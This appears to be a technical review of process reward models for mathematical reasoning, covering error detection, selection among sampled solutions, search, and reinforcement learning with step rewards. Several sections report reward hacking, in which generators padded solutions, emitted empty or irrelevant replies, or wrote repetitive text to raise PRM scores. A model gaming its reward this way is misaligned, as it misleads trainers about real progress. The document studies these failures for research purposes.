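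A more recent model, Gemini-3.1, was still better at judging single steps than at finding the first error. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* tested it on 100 synthetic non-mathematical solutions and found 94.1% accuracy on steps and 82.5% on first errors. The authors attribute the gap to two distinct abilities, but a gap is expected anyway, because finding an error at step 5 requires judging five steps correctly in a row. At 94.1% accuracy per step, a model would do that about 74% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

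How hard an error is to find also depends on which model made it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all best at finding the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator of the three, with 4 of its 72 solutions entirely correct. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both worst at finding Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors. A PRM that works well on one generator's solutions may therefore miss many more errors in a stronger generator's solutions.

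## Choosing among sampled solutions from weaker and stronger generators

A PRM that helps one generator may add little to a better one, which makes fewer and perhaps subtler mistakes. Experiments that pair the same reward model with stronger generators mostly find that the benefit shrinks. With reasoning models it has sometimes disappeared, but these models also write much longer and messier solutions than those most PRMs are trained on, so capability isn't the only difference.

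### How much room there is above voting

Best-of-N accuracy cannot exceed pass@N, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among N samples. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference between pass@N and the accuracy actually achieved.

Majority voting is the useful baseline for a reward model, and it takes almost no extra computation once the solutions have been sampled. If the reward model is compared with a single attempt instead, its measured gain includes improvement that voting would have produced anyway.

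A reward model can beat voting only on problems where the correct answer appears among the samples but isn't the most common one. If a generator solves a problem in 5% of attempts, eight samples contain a correct solution 34% of the time and 64 samples contain one 96% of the time, but voting will usually miss it. If the generator solves the problem in 70% of attempts, voting will nearly always get it right. A stronger generator moves some problems from the first group to the second, but it also occasionally solves problems that the weaker one almost never did, so the reward model's potential gain over voting doesn't necessarily shrink.

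It hardly shrank when Zhang and colleagues compared two Qwen generators specialised in mathematics. The table gives average accuracy over seven problem sets, with eight solutions per problem.

| Generator | Majority voting | 7B PRM | 72B PRM | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 66.2% | 67.6% | 69.3% | 74.7% |
| 72 billion parameters | 70.2% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 77.5% |

The larger PRM recovered 3.1 of the 8.5 points between voting and the ceiling with the smaller generator, and 0.5 of 7.3 points with the larger one. An ORM of the same size did about equally well with the larger generator, at 70.8%.

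With the larger generator, the smaller PRM scored below voting on average, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that a 7-billion-parameter PRM struggles to supervise a 72-billion-parameter model. But this result is due to a single problem set, the multiple-choice science and mathematics questions of MMLU STEM, where voting scored 84.9% and the PRM 76.4%. On the other six sets, the smaller PRM beat voting by an average of 1.0 points, compared with 1.5 points with the smaller generator. The larger PRM's lead on those six sets fell from 2.4 points with the smaller generator to 1.0 with the larger one. The benefit of using a PRM therefore shrinks with the larger generator, but the overall averages overstate the drop.

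Taking more samples raises the score of a perfect selector faster than it raises the PRM's score. With 64 solutions per problem from the smaller generator, on a partly different and harder group of problem sets, voting scored 56.3%, the larger PRM scored 59.2%, and a perfect selector would have scored 76.3%. The PRM therefore gained about 3 of the 20 points available over voting.

The same pattern appears in programming. Chen and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter PRM trained on mathematics to choose among programs from three generators. Averaged over four problem sets, the PRM beat voting by about 4.7 points when the generator was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, 2.4 points when it was the 32-billion-parameter version, and 1.1 points when it was QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model.

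### Why better generators' mistakes are harder to catch

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested how a generator's ability affects verification of its solutions. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters as both generators and verifiers. Each generator wrote 64 solutions to each of 2,347 mathematics problems, from grade-school to competition level. The verifiers read up to eight of these per problem, wrote out their reasoning and judged each solution correct or incorrect.

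These verifiers evaluate whole solutions rather than individual steps, so the results are only indirect evidence about PRMs. Still, a mistake that a language model misses even after writing out its checks is probably hard for a PRM to catch too.

As the generators got better, the verifiers accepted slightly more of the correct solutions but rejected far fewer of the wrong ones. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared the generators on problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, so the stronger model wasn't simply failing on a harder set. Wrong solutions from weak generators contained contradictions or visible slips, while those from strong generators were more likely to contain one early mistake, such as an overlooked case, and then follow consistently from it.

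Grading errors could account for part of the drop. If the automatic grader wrongly rejects 1% of right answers, those answers make up about 1% of the apparent failures for a generator that is right half the time, but about 16% for one that is right 95% of the time. A verifier that correctly accepts them is counted as missing a mistake. Zhou and colleagues used a language model as a second grader to reduce this problem, and grading errors alone seem unlikely to explain a fall from 68% to 17%.

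To see how much the rejection rate matters, suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and we pick at random from the solutions it accepts.

| Generator's pass rate | After checking, if the verifier rejects 68% of wrong solutions | After checking, if it rejects 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 11% |
| 50% | 74% | 52% |
| 90% | 96% | 91% |

The gain is largest in the middle row because a very weak generator produces few correct solutions to keep, while a very strong one produces few wrong solutions to remove. Zhou and colleagues also found that gains peaked for weak to medium generators. Some of that peak would appear even if every generator's mistakes were equally easy to detect, but the difference between the two columns comes entirely from how detectable the mistakes are.

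Checking can bring a weaker generator close to a stronger one. With GPT-4o as the verifier, Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B fell from 10.3 points to 2.5, closing 75.7% of the gap. That figure covers only 181 fairly easy problems, which the 15 models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average. Over whole datasets, checking usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weak and a strong generator. The study measures the share of accepted solutions that are correct and has no voting baseline, so we don't know how much of the gap voting would have closed without a verifier.

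GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier narrowed as the generators improved, and with strong generators neither added more than about 10 points. On hard problems, verification accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, however good the verifier was at solving problems. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. In 39% of the cases where they rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, their own solution contained an error.

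Combining several verifiers may work better than enlarging one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues weight each reward model or judge by its estimated accuracy. They infer this accuracy mostly from how the verifiers agree and disagree, using labels for only about 1% of the data. Their method beat voting by 13.5% on average across mathematics and other reasoning tasks. With 70-billion-parameter generators, it improved on a single attempt by 14.5%. Different verifiers apparently miss different mistakes, so the others may catch a mistake that one misses.

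### Search across generator sizes

When a PRM guides a search, such as the beam search used to test progress rewards, the generator can reach solutions that independent sampling would rarely produce, so pass@N is no longer a strict upper limit.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that the best way to use extra computation depends on both the problem and the base model, and that the hardest questions benefit very little. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to more generators and reward models. It tested best-of-N, beam search and a variant that runs several separate beam searches to keep the solutions diverse. The table gives its results for Qwen2.5 generators on 500 MATH problems. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of voting's errors that the PRM removed.

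| Generator's parameters | One attempt | Majority voting | Best PRM method | Share of voting's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% | 55% |
| 1.5 billion | 54.4% | 68.4% | 85.6% | 54% |
| 3 billion | 64.0% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 46% |
| 7 billion | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% | 45% |
| 14 billion | 80.2% | 85.6% | 91.0% | 38% |
| 32 billion | 82.4% | 87.0% | 90.6% | 28% |
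| 72 billion | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% | 36% |

The gain over voting falls from 29.2 points for the smallest generator to 4.6 for the largest. Much of that fall is unavoidable, since a generator that already scores 87% can't gain 29 points. But the share of errors removed also falls, from more than half to about a third, so having less room for improvement explains only part of the decline.

These gains are probably too high. The study picks the best method by its accuracy against the known answers, whereas a developer would have to choose in advance. Much stronger models also helped the weak generators. The 7-billion-parameter generator scored 91.0% with a 72-billion-parameter PRM, 7.4 points above voting. With a PRM of its own size, it scored 88.0%, 4.4 points above voting.

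In one study, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 72.2% on MATH with a budget of 512, just ahead of the 71.4% that Llama's 405-billion-parameter model scored in one attempt. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder competition problems, the small model solved three and the large one seven. The size comparison in the study's title counts only the generators, although the PRMs had up to 72 billion parameters.

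Small generators did best with search and large ones with best-of-N. Liu and colleagues explain that strong models can choose good steps without a PRM's guidance. Another reason may be that search lets PRM errors affect a solution at many more points. If a PRM wrongly rejects a good but unfamiliar step, search may discard the whole approach, while best-of-N can still select from other complete solutions.

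Zhang and colleagues found that the simplest kind of search had no advantage over choosing among finished solutions, even with a fairly weak generator. They had a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen model propose eight versions of each step and kept the one their 72-billion-parameter PRM scored highest. This search reached 66.6%, compared with 62.5% for voting and 66.5% for choosing among eight finished solutions with an ORM of the same size.

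Search can also do worse than voting when the PRM was trained on a different generator's solutions. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, this happened in searches guided by the Math-Shepherd PRM and two PRMs from the RLHFlow project, while searches guided by the Qwen PRMs improved steadily with more computation. Searches with the RLHFlow PRM trained on solutions averaging 333 tokens also used nearly twice as many tokens as searches with the one trained on solutions averaging 237. If PRMs are this sensitive to length, they are likely to have trouble with solutions from reasoning models, which often run to thousands of tokens.

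### Reranking solutions from reasoning models

Feng and colleagues tested whether the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM could improve on voting when choosing among solutions from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning models that had outperformed it at finding first errors. They also had each reasoning model score its own solutions, a method they call Self-PRM. The problems came from two years of AIME and from a Chinese olympiad, CNMO. The table converts their percentages for 64 samples into the number of problems solved.

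| Generator and method | AIME 2024 (of 30) | AIME 2025 (of 30) | CNMO 2024 (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, majority voting | 26 | 23 | 15 |
| QwQ-32B, Qwen PRM | 26 | 23 | 15 |
| QwQ-32B, scoring its own solutions | 27 | 24 | 15 |
| QwQ-32B, at least one correct sample | 28 | 28 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1, majority voting | 26 | 23 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen PRM | 26 | 23 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1, scoring its own solutions | 26 | 25 | 15 |
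| DeepSeek-R1, at least one correct sample | 28 | 28 | 16 |

On all three sets, the external PRM solved as many problems as voting. A better selection method could have solved more, since QwQ-32B's samples included a correct solution for nine problems that voting missed, and DeepSeek-R1's did for eight. Including the runs with 8, 16 and 32 samples, the PRM beat voting in two of 24 comparisons, tied in 17 and lost in five, usually by a single problem.

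Feng and colleagues report that self-scoring consistently improves accuracy, but the evidence is thin. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so QwQ-32B's rise from 86.7% to 90.0% represents one more problem solved. In total, self-scoring solved two more problems than voting for each model. QwQ-32B also gained one problem on CNMO with 32 samples, but that gain disappeared with 64.

The models were also poor judges of their own solutions to hard problems. On one CNMO problem, QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its 64 solutions, but only two of those 55 were right. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 39 of its 64 solutions to the same problem, and ten were right. Feng and colleagues conclude that stronger solvers evaluate themselves more reliably. But DeepSeek-R1 had produced 19 right solutions, while QwQ-32B had produced only three. For both models, a random pick from all 64 solutions was slightly more likely to be right than a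 random pick from the accepted ones (30% versus 26% for DeepSeek-R1, and 5% versus 4% for QwQ-32B).

Self-scoring helped a little across all the listed hard problems. Keeping only the solutions each model accepted raised the share of correct ones from 2.3% to 3.4% for QwQ-32B and from 11.9% to 18.3% for DeepSeek-R1. Each model accepted about a third of its correct solutions and about a fifth of its wrong ones. This suggests that the two were about equally good at judging, and that DeepSeek-R1 ended with a higher share because more of its solutions were correct to begin with. However, QwQ-32B's figures rest on only 18 correct solutions.

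One result seems to point the other way. Liu and colleagues used PRMs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 63.3% with one attempt to 83.3%, a gain of six problems. But voting alone might have produced much of that gain, and they give no voting score for this model.

### Why long solutions may mislead a PRM

PRMs may fail with reasoning models because these models can correct their own mistakes partway through a solution. A reasoning model might make the bracket error in the fraction problem, catch it when checking the answer, then fix it and finish with 14. A PRM that works as intended gives the wrong step a score near zero. If the ranking uses the lowest step score, as in the test by Feng and colleagues, this correct solution could rank below a wrong one whose mistake the PRM missed.

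The product rule's penalty for length also becomes severe, since 300 steps that each score 0.99 multiply to only 0.05. Many of those steps will be remarks such as "let me check that", which are neither right nor wrong and rarely appear in the polished solutions that PRMs learn from.

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) compared weaker and stronger generators. At each step, the generator proposed five continuations and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM chose one. The table compares the results with a single unguided attempt.

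| Generator | Kind | MATH, unguided | MATH, with PRM | OlympiadBench, unguided | OlympiadBench, with PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Standard | 36% | 48.0% | 11% | 18.8% |
| Mathstral-7B | Standard | 40% | 54.6% | 17% | 24.6% |
| NuminaMath-7B | Standard | 43% | 52.2% | 19% | 21.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Standard | 66% | 68.8% | 30% | 36.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 54% | 49.4% | 24% | 41.5% |
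| gpt-oss-20B | Reasoning | 72% | 70.0% | 47% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 74% | 72.8% | 51% | 48.4% |

The PRM helped every standard model on both sets and mostly made the reasoning models slightly worse. The large exception was R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which gained 17.5 points on OlympiadBench. The paper's conclusion that PRMs consistently fail to help reasoning models does not account for this gain.

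Capability could explain some of this, because the strongest standard model also gained the least on MATH. But it can't explain all of it, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B started below Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and still lost accuracy. DeepSeekMath was also trained with reinforcement learning but writes ordinary short solutions, and it gained 12 points on MATH. Dontsov and colleagues therefore suspect the long thinking style more than reinforcement learning itself.

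The reasoning models' starting scores look surprisingly low, though. Liu and colleagues report 92.4% on the same MATH problems for a similar model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The experiment may have cut long solutions short or failed to extract some answers, which would make the table weaker evidence of how PRMs would work with these models in normal use. The table also has no voting baseline.

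To find out what the PRM responds to, Dontsov and colleagues first trained simple linear models to predict its score from the activity in each of its 28 layers. For standard solutions, the early layers predicted almost nothing, and accuracy improved gradually in the second half of the network. For solutions from reasoning models, the second layer explained more than 60% of the variation in scores. Early layers mostly represent surface properties of the text, so the PRM may be scoring these solutions partly on those properties.

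They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that are easier to interpret, and found 50 features that were more active on solutions from reasoning models. Ten responded to mathematical content and 40 to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and unusual characters.

This second result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers selected features that distinguish the two kinds of solution, and formatting is one of the most obvious differences between them. A feature can also detect formatting without affecting the score. A more direct test would be to vary only a solution's formatting and check whether its score changes.

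### PRMs trained on long solutions

If the mismatch is the problem, training a PRM on long solutions should help. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, first confirmed that an existing PRM had trouble with them. They used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM to score solutions that DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini reasoning model wrote for 1,000 problems. The scores for the two models' thinking overlapped heavily, while those for their short final write-ups separated more clearly. This shows that the PRM reacts differently to the two kinds of text, although clearer separation isn't necessarily more accurate.

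Their own PRM, built on a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, learned from about 10,000 long solutions. The label for each thinking step combines three scores:

- **Alignment:** how similar the step is in meaning to the corresponding step of the final write-up.
- **Quality:** how sound GPT-4o judges the step to be.
- **Coherence:** how well the step follows from the one before, compared with steps taken from unrelated solutions.

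The alignment score rewards thinking that resembles the final write-up, even when the write-up is wrong, and penalises useful attempts that the model later abandoned. Zou and colleagues added the quality score partly to avoid penalising such attempts.

A fourth label covers the whole solution. GPT-4o extracts the general strategy, another model tries to solve the problem by following it, and the label is that second model's success rate. This resembles a Monte Carlo label, but for a plan instead of a step. Both labels depend on how capable the model attempting the problem is.

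Each solution's ranking score is the average of the PRM's step scores plus its score for the whole solution. In a solution of several hundred steps, one mistake that the model later corrects has little effect on the average, but it could decide the ranking if solutions were ranked by their lowest step score. An uncorrected mistake also has little effect on the average, so the score for the whole solution is needed to detect it.

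Zou and colleagues report an average gain of 6.3% from best-of-N selection with this PRM. Its accuracy kept rising as the number of samples grew, while the older PRMs improved little. It also outperformed voting. In another test, they used each of several PRMs to select 1,000 training examples from 59,000 long solutions, then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on each selection. The model trained on the new PRM's selection solved 84.8% of the MATH problems, compared with 77.0% for the 72-billion-parameter PRM's selection and 78.8% for one made by humans.

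The best-of-N test used the same 14-billion-parameter model as its generator, an ordinary chat model that had learned by imitation to write long solutions. It solved 40% of the AIME 2024 problems in the paper's tests, while QwQ-32B solved 73% in one attempt. The best-of-N result is good evidence that a PRM can learn to score long solutions, but not that a PRM would add anything to voting over solutions from a generator as strong as QwQ-32B.

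## Experiments that train the generator on step rewards

Best-of-N selection leaves the generator unchanged, so a PRM's mistakes affect only the choice of solution. In reinforcement learning, the generator learns to produce whatever the PRM overrates, so the scores can rise while the solutions get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. The generator that learned to open every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" was a mild case, and later experiments produced much worse ones.

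### How step scores enter the update

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many later experiments use. For each problem, the generator writes a group of G solutions, and the method compares each solution with the rest of the group. With outcome rewards, every token of solution i gets the same advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

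Here r_i is the solution's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. In the earlier fraction problem, three of the eight solutions were right, so with rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, each right solution gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77. If all eight were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the generator would learn nothing from the problem.

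With step rewards, the PRM scores every step, and GRPO normalises each score against all the step scores in the group. A token in step t then gets the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards:

A_i,t = the sum over j ≥ t of (r_i,j − mean(R)) / std(R)

Suppose the step scores in the group average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.30. The solution with the bracket error has step scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.08 and 0.05. Its advantage is −4.9 at step 5, where the error is, and −2.5 at step 1. Training discourages the error most, but it also discourages the correct opening because an error follows it.

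Shao and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter generator and found that step rewards worked better than outcome rewards on two problem sets. They show the result as curves, without exact numbers. The generator was weak, since a model of that size trained on the team's mathematical text scored only 23.8% on GSM8K and 13.6% on MATH before any instruction training. The team built its main reward model from a 7-billion-parameter base model. If the comparison used that reward model, the generator was much less capable than the model scoring it.

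Reinforcement learning also raised the team's 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. Accuracy under majority voting improved, but the share of problems with at least one correct solution among many samples did not. Training made the model give correct answers more often on problems it could already sometimes solve.

### Why adding up step scores can reward padding

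The sum in the step formula gives the generator an incentive to write more high-scoring lines, whether or not they help. Suppose the generator puts ten lines restating the problem before the flawed solution, and the PRM gives each line 0.98 because it contains no errors. For simplicity, the table keeps the group's mean and standard deviation fixed.

| Solution | Sum of normalised scores | Average score | Lowest score |
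|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, six steps at 0.95 | +3.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Bracket error, six steps | −2.5 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Bracket error after ten lines of padding | +3.5 | 0.87 | 0.05 |

When step rewards are summed, the padded wrong solution scores higher than the correct one. In practice, the padding would raise the group's mean and so reduce its own advantage, but each line that scores above the mean still adds to the total. Averaging is much harder to exploit, since it would take more than 55 such lines to lift the wrong solution above the correct one. No amount of padding changes the lowest step score.

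In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) introduced PURE, a method that computes returns from the lowest step score in a solution. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that lowest score as its return. Later steps get zero because they didn't cause the worst step. This brings the training objective closer to best-of-N selection by the lowest step score.

PURE needs only one change to the usual code. It replaces each step score r_i with

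r_i* = r_i × exp(−r_i / T) / (sum over j of exp(−r_j / T))

and adds up the results as before. A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest scores. With T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, steps 5 and 6 of the flawed solution get about 43% and 57% of the weight, and the total is 0.06.

The generator failed in training through a variant of padding. The PRM can give negative scores, and in one nine-step solution it correctly gave them to the wrong steps. It gave good scores to the first three steps, which only planned the solution. Training on summed scores raised the probability of the planning steps and lowered that of the wrong steps, so the generator learned to plan without solving anything. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator, this training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, average accuracy had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training.

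The minimum also has a weakness, because a generator can avoid low scores by writing almost nothing. With PRM rewards alone, the generator eventually produced replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. Such a line contains no error, and a PRM that processes text from left to right scores it without information about whether a solution will follow. This happened at update 270 in the main run, and in some form in every run that used only PRM rewards. With a different baseline, the generator put its entire solution into one very long step, so the PRM could not score parts of the solution separately.

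Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this collapse in their main runs. But when the team doubled the weight of the step rewards, the generator began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. Both the answer check and the PRM accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Results from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 generators on about 8,000 MATH problems, with a PRM built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained on PRM800K. The table gives average accuracy on five competition-level problem sets. The mixed runs used step rewards on every problem and final-answer rewards on a tenth of them.

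| Generator | Before training | Final-answer rewards | PRM rewards | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |

(The paper reports 49.3% for PRM rewards in the last row, but the five scores average 48.3%.)

PRM rewards alone did about as well as final-answer rewards and needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy. Runs that combined the two rewards did best. From the generator with the lowest starting accuracy to the one with the highest, their leads over final-answer rewards were 2.7, 3.8 and 5.0 points. This increase depends on AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems on which the last combined run solved nine more than the final-answer run. Without that set, the leads are 3.4, 3.5 and 0.6 points, which would suggest that the benefit shrinks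 as starting accuracy rises. The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, so small differences mean little.

Gadetsky and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with their unsupervised PRM and with its counterpart trained on PRM800K's human labels. The averages cover three of the five problem sets, and the starting figures are from Cheng and colleagues.

| Generator | Before training | Final-answer rewards | Unsupervised PRM | PRM trained on human labels |
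|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 38.1% | 43.2% | 47.3% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.5% | 47.7% | 48.6% | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.6% | 52.6% | 54.3% | Collapsed |

The unsupervised PRM's lead over final-answer rewards is largest for the smallest generator, at 4.1 points, but the baseline may account for more of that lead than the step rewards do. Cheng and colleagues' final-answer run for this generator reached 46.0% on the same three sets, which would cut the lead to 1.3 points. With their runs as the baseline, the lead is −0.5 and +1.6 points for the two larger generators. The two studies show no reliable trend in the lead across this narrow range of starting accuracies.

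These experiments show that a more capable generator can exploit a PRM faster. Training against the human-labelled PRM collapsed within 50 updates for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only after several hundred for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Adding final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the larger model's collapse in this case. Both mathematics models completed training with the unsupervised PRM without any sign of hacking, although Qwen2.5-7B eventually exploited it too.

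Gadetsky and colleagues could not fully explain why their PRM held up better. It was not better at finding errors, with an average F1 of 48.4 on ProcessBench compared with 57.5 for Cheng and colleagues' PRM, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B still learned to exploit. The quality of the human labels may be part of the problem, since Shao and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are wrong. These results support Agrawal and colleagues' argument that developers should judge a PRM by its effect on the generator it trains.

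In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026), Palandye, Glick and Kaul trained a much smaller generator, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K with GRPO and found a larger gap. They scored steps with a program rather than a PRM. The program compared the calculation in each step with those in the reference solution, and the reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

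| Reward | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.1% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% |
| 10% steps, 90% final answer | 49.3% |
| 50% steps, 50% final answer | 57.4% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% |
| Steps only | 63.7% |

The ten-point lead is the largest in this group of experiments, and it occurred with the weakest generator. But the starting figure comes from asking for an answer without written reasoning, so some of the improvement in every row could come from learning to write out steps. The step reward came from a reference solution, so it was more dependable than a PRM's scores. It also included much of the outcome reward, because the last calculation in a reference solution usually gives the answer.

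Palandye and colleagues' measurements suggest that step rewards made the reasoning worse, although their abstract reports an improvement. On 45 test questions, they judged 22% of the steps-only model's solutions to be logically valid, compared with 40% for the final-answer model and 56% before training. The steps-only solutions also differed most from the reference length, by 6.5 steps against 3.6. A smaller share of their steps matched the reference, 64% against 77%, even though the reward measured this match. The model had apparently learned to write many extra steps, some of which contradicted each other, despite the penalty for length. The mixture with 90% of the weight on steps avoided this and had the highest share of valid solutions, at 60%. These figures are rough because they come from only 45 questions, but as in PURE's results, a small amount of final-answer reward helped to limit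 the problems with step rewards.

### Reward models that learn alongside the generator

Continued training can keep a PRM from going out of date as the generator changes. In DeepSeekMath, Shao and colleagues paused generator training to retrain the reward model on the generator's latest solutions, mixed with 10% of the older data. Two rounds improved their 7-billion-parameter model, with most of the gain in the first.

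PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, updates the reward model continuously. It needs no step labels because it uses the implicit rewards of Yuan and colleagues, which compare the probabilities that two language models give to each token. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers newer methods, the generator writes a group of solutions to each problem, and a program checks their final answers. PRIME trains the implicit PRM on these results, and the PRM gives each token a reward. PRIME adds these token rewards to the outcome reward, compares each solution with the others in its group, and updates the generator.

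This makes some kinds of hacking self-correcting. If the PRM gives high rewards to restatements of the problem, the generator will learn to write more of them, including in solutions that fail. Those failures become training examples, and the PRM stops rewarding the habit. But the correction depends on final answers, so a habit that leads to right answers by bad reasoning would continue to earn rewards.

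PRIME's final accuracy is close to that of simpler methods. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a PRIME model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.9% on the five problem sets, up from a starting accuracy of 39.5%. Two models trained from the same base with final-answer rewards alone reached 48.0% and 48.3%. The comparison is loose because the training recipes differed, but it suggests that the token rewards gave that model no large benefit.

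*rePIRL* (2026) also trains its reward model on the generator's current solutions, but it adds solutions from an expert. This approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from examples of good behaviour instead of starting with a known one. In each round, the reward model learns from the combined set, then scores the generator's solutions to provide rewards for the generator's next update. The expert solutions could matter most for a weak generator. If it never solves a problem, PRIME has only failures to learn from, while *rePIRL* still has a successful example. To limit reward hacking, *rePIRL* also trains its reward model on the average of a solution's token rewards instead of their sum.

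### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without a PRM

DeepSeek reported an advantage for step rewards in 2024 but left them out of its best-known reasoning model a year later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base by rewarding only correct final answers and the requested format. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with majority voting. The model also developed a habit of checking its own work, without any reward for individual steps.

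The team gives three reasons for dropping PRMs. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to check whether a step is correct, because model-generated labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. Finally, they argue that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes extra computation and complicates training. They accept that PRMs are good at ranking solutions and guiding search, but in their large-scale reinforcement learning experiments the benefit was small compared with the extra computation. They add that their failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

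Hacking is the best supported of the three reasons, because it also occurred in the later experiments with PURE. The team avoided all learned reward models for mathematics, including outcome reward models, because of hacking. When they used a learned reward for general helpfulness, they limited it to the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer training led to hacking. Defining a step is also harder for a model like R1-Zero, whose solutions could run to 32,768 tokens and later 65,536, with many false starts and corrections. DeepSeekMath's solutions had at most 1,024 tokens. The claim about compute is harder to assess, since the discussion omits accuracy figures for the runs with a PRM and details of how the team trained it.

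The base model's ability helps explain why rewarding final answers was enough. R1-Zero generated 16 solutions to each training problem. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, at least one of 16 solutions will be right 93% of the time, so the model can learn from most such problems. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one right solution falls to 15%.

DeepSeek's attempts with weaker base models fit this account. The same kind of training did not meaningfully improve the AIME performance of models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their solutions became repetitive as they grew longer, and the extra reasoning didn't improve accuracy. Base models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters all improved substantially. Factors other than size also mattered. Qwen2-Math-7B, which had specialised mathematical pretraining, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about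 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

DeepSeek helped a weaker model without step rewards by training it to imitate a stronger one. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning on final answers, while the same base model scored 72.6% after learning to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Like step rewards, imitation gives detailed guidance at every step, but it needs no PRM if a stronger model is available to copy.

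### Using step scores without maximising them

Several newer methods use a PRM in ways that reduce the generator's incentive to exploit it. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROF, which uses a PRM to choose which solutions to train on. The generator writes more solutions than it needs, and PROF checks their final answers and keeps a balanced set of right and wrong ones. It keeps the right solutions with the highest average step scores, along with either a random selection of the wrong solutions or those with the lowest scores. The generator then trains on the final-answer rewards of the remaining solutions.

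A wrong solution can't get a positive reward under PROF, however highly the PRM scores it, so the padded solution to the fraction problem would gain nothing. PROF also lowers the ranking of solutions with a single step or a very large number of steps, two of the tricks that PURE's generators learned. Training still favors solutions that the PRM scores highly to some extent, because correct solutions with high scores are more likely to stay in the training set. However, a high score adds no extra reward once a solution is in the set.

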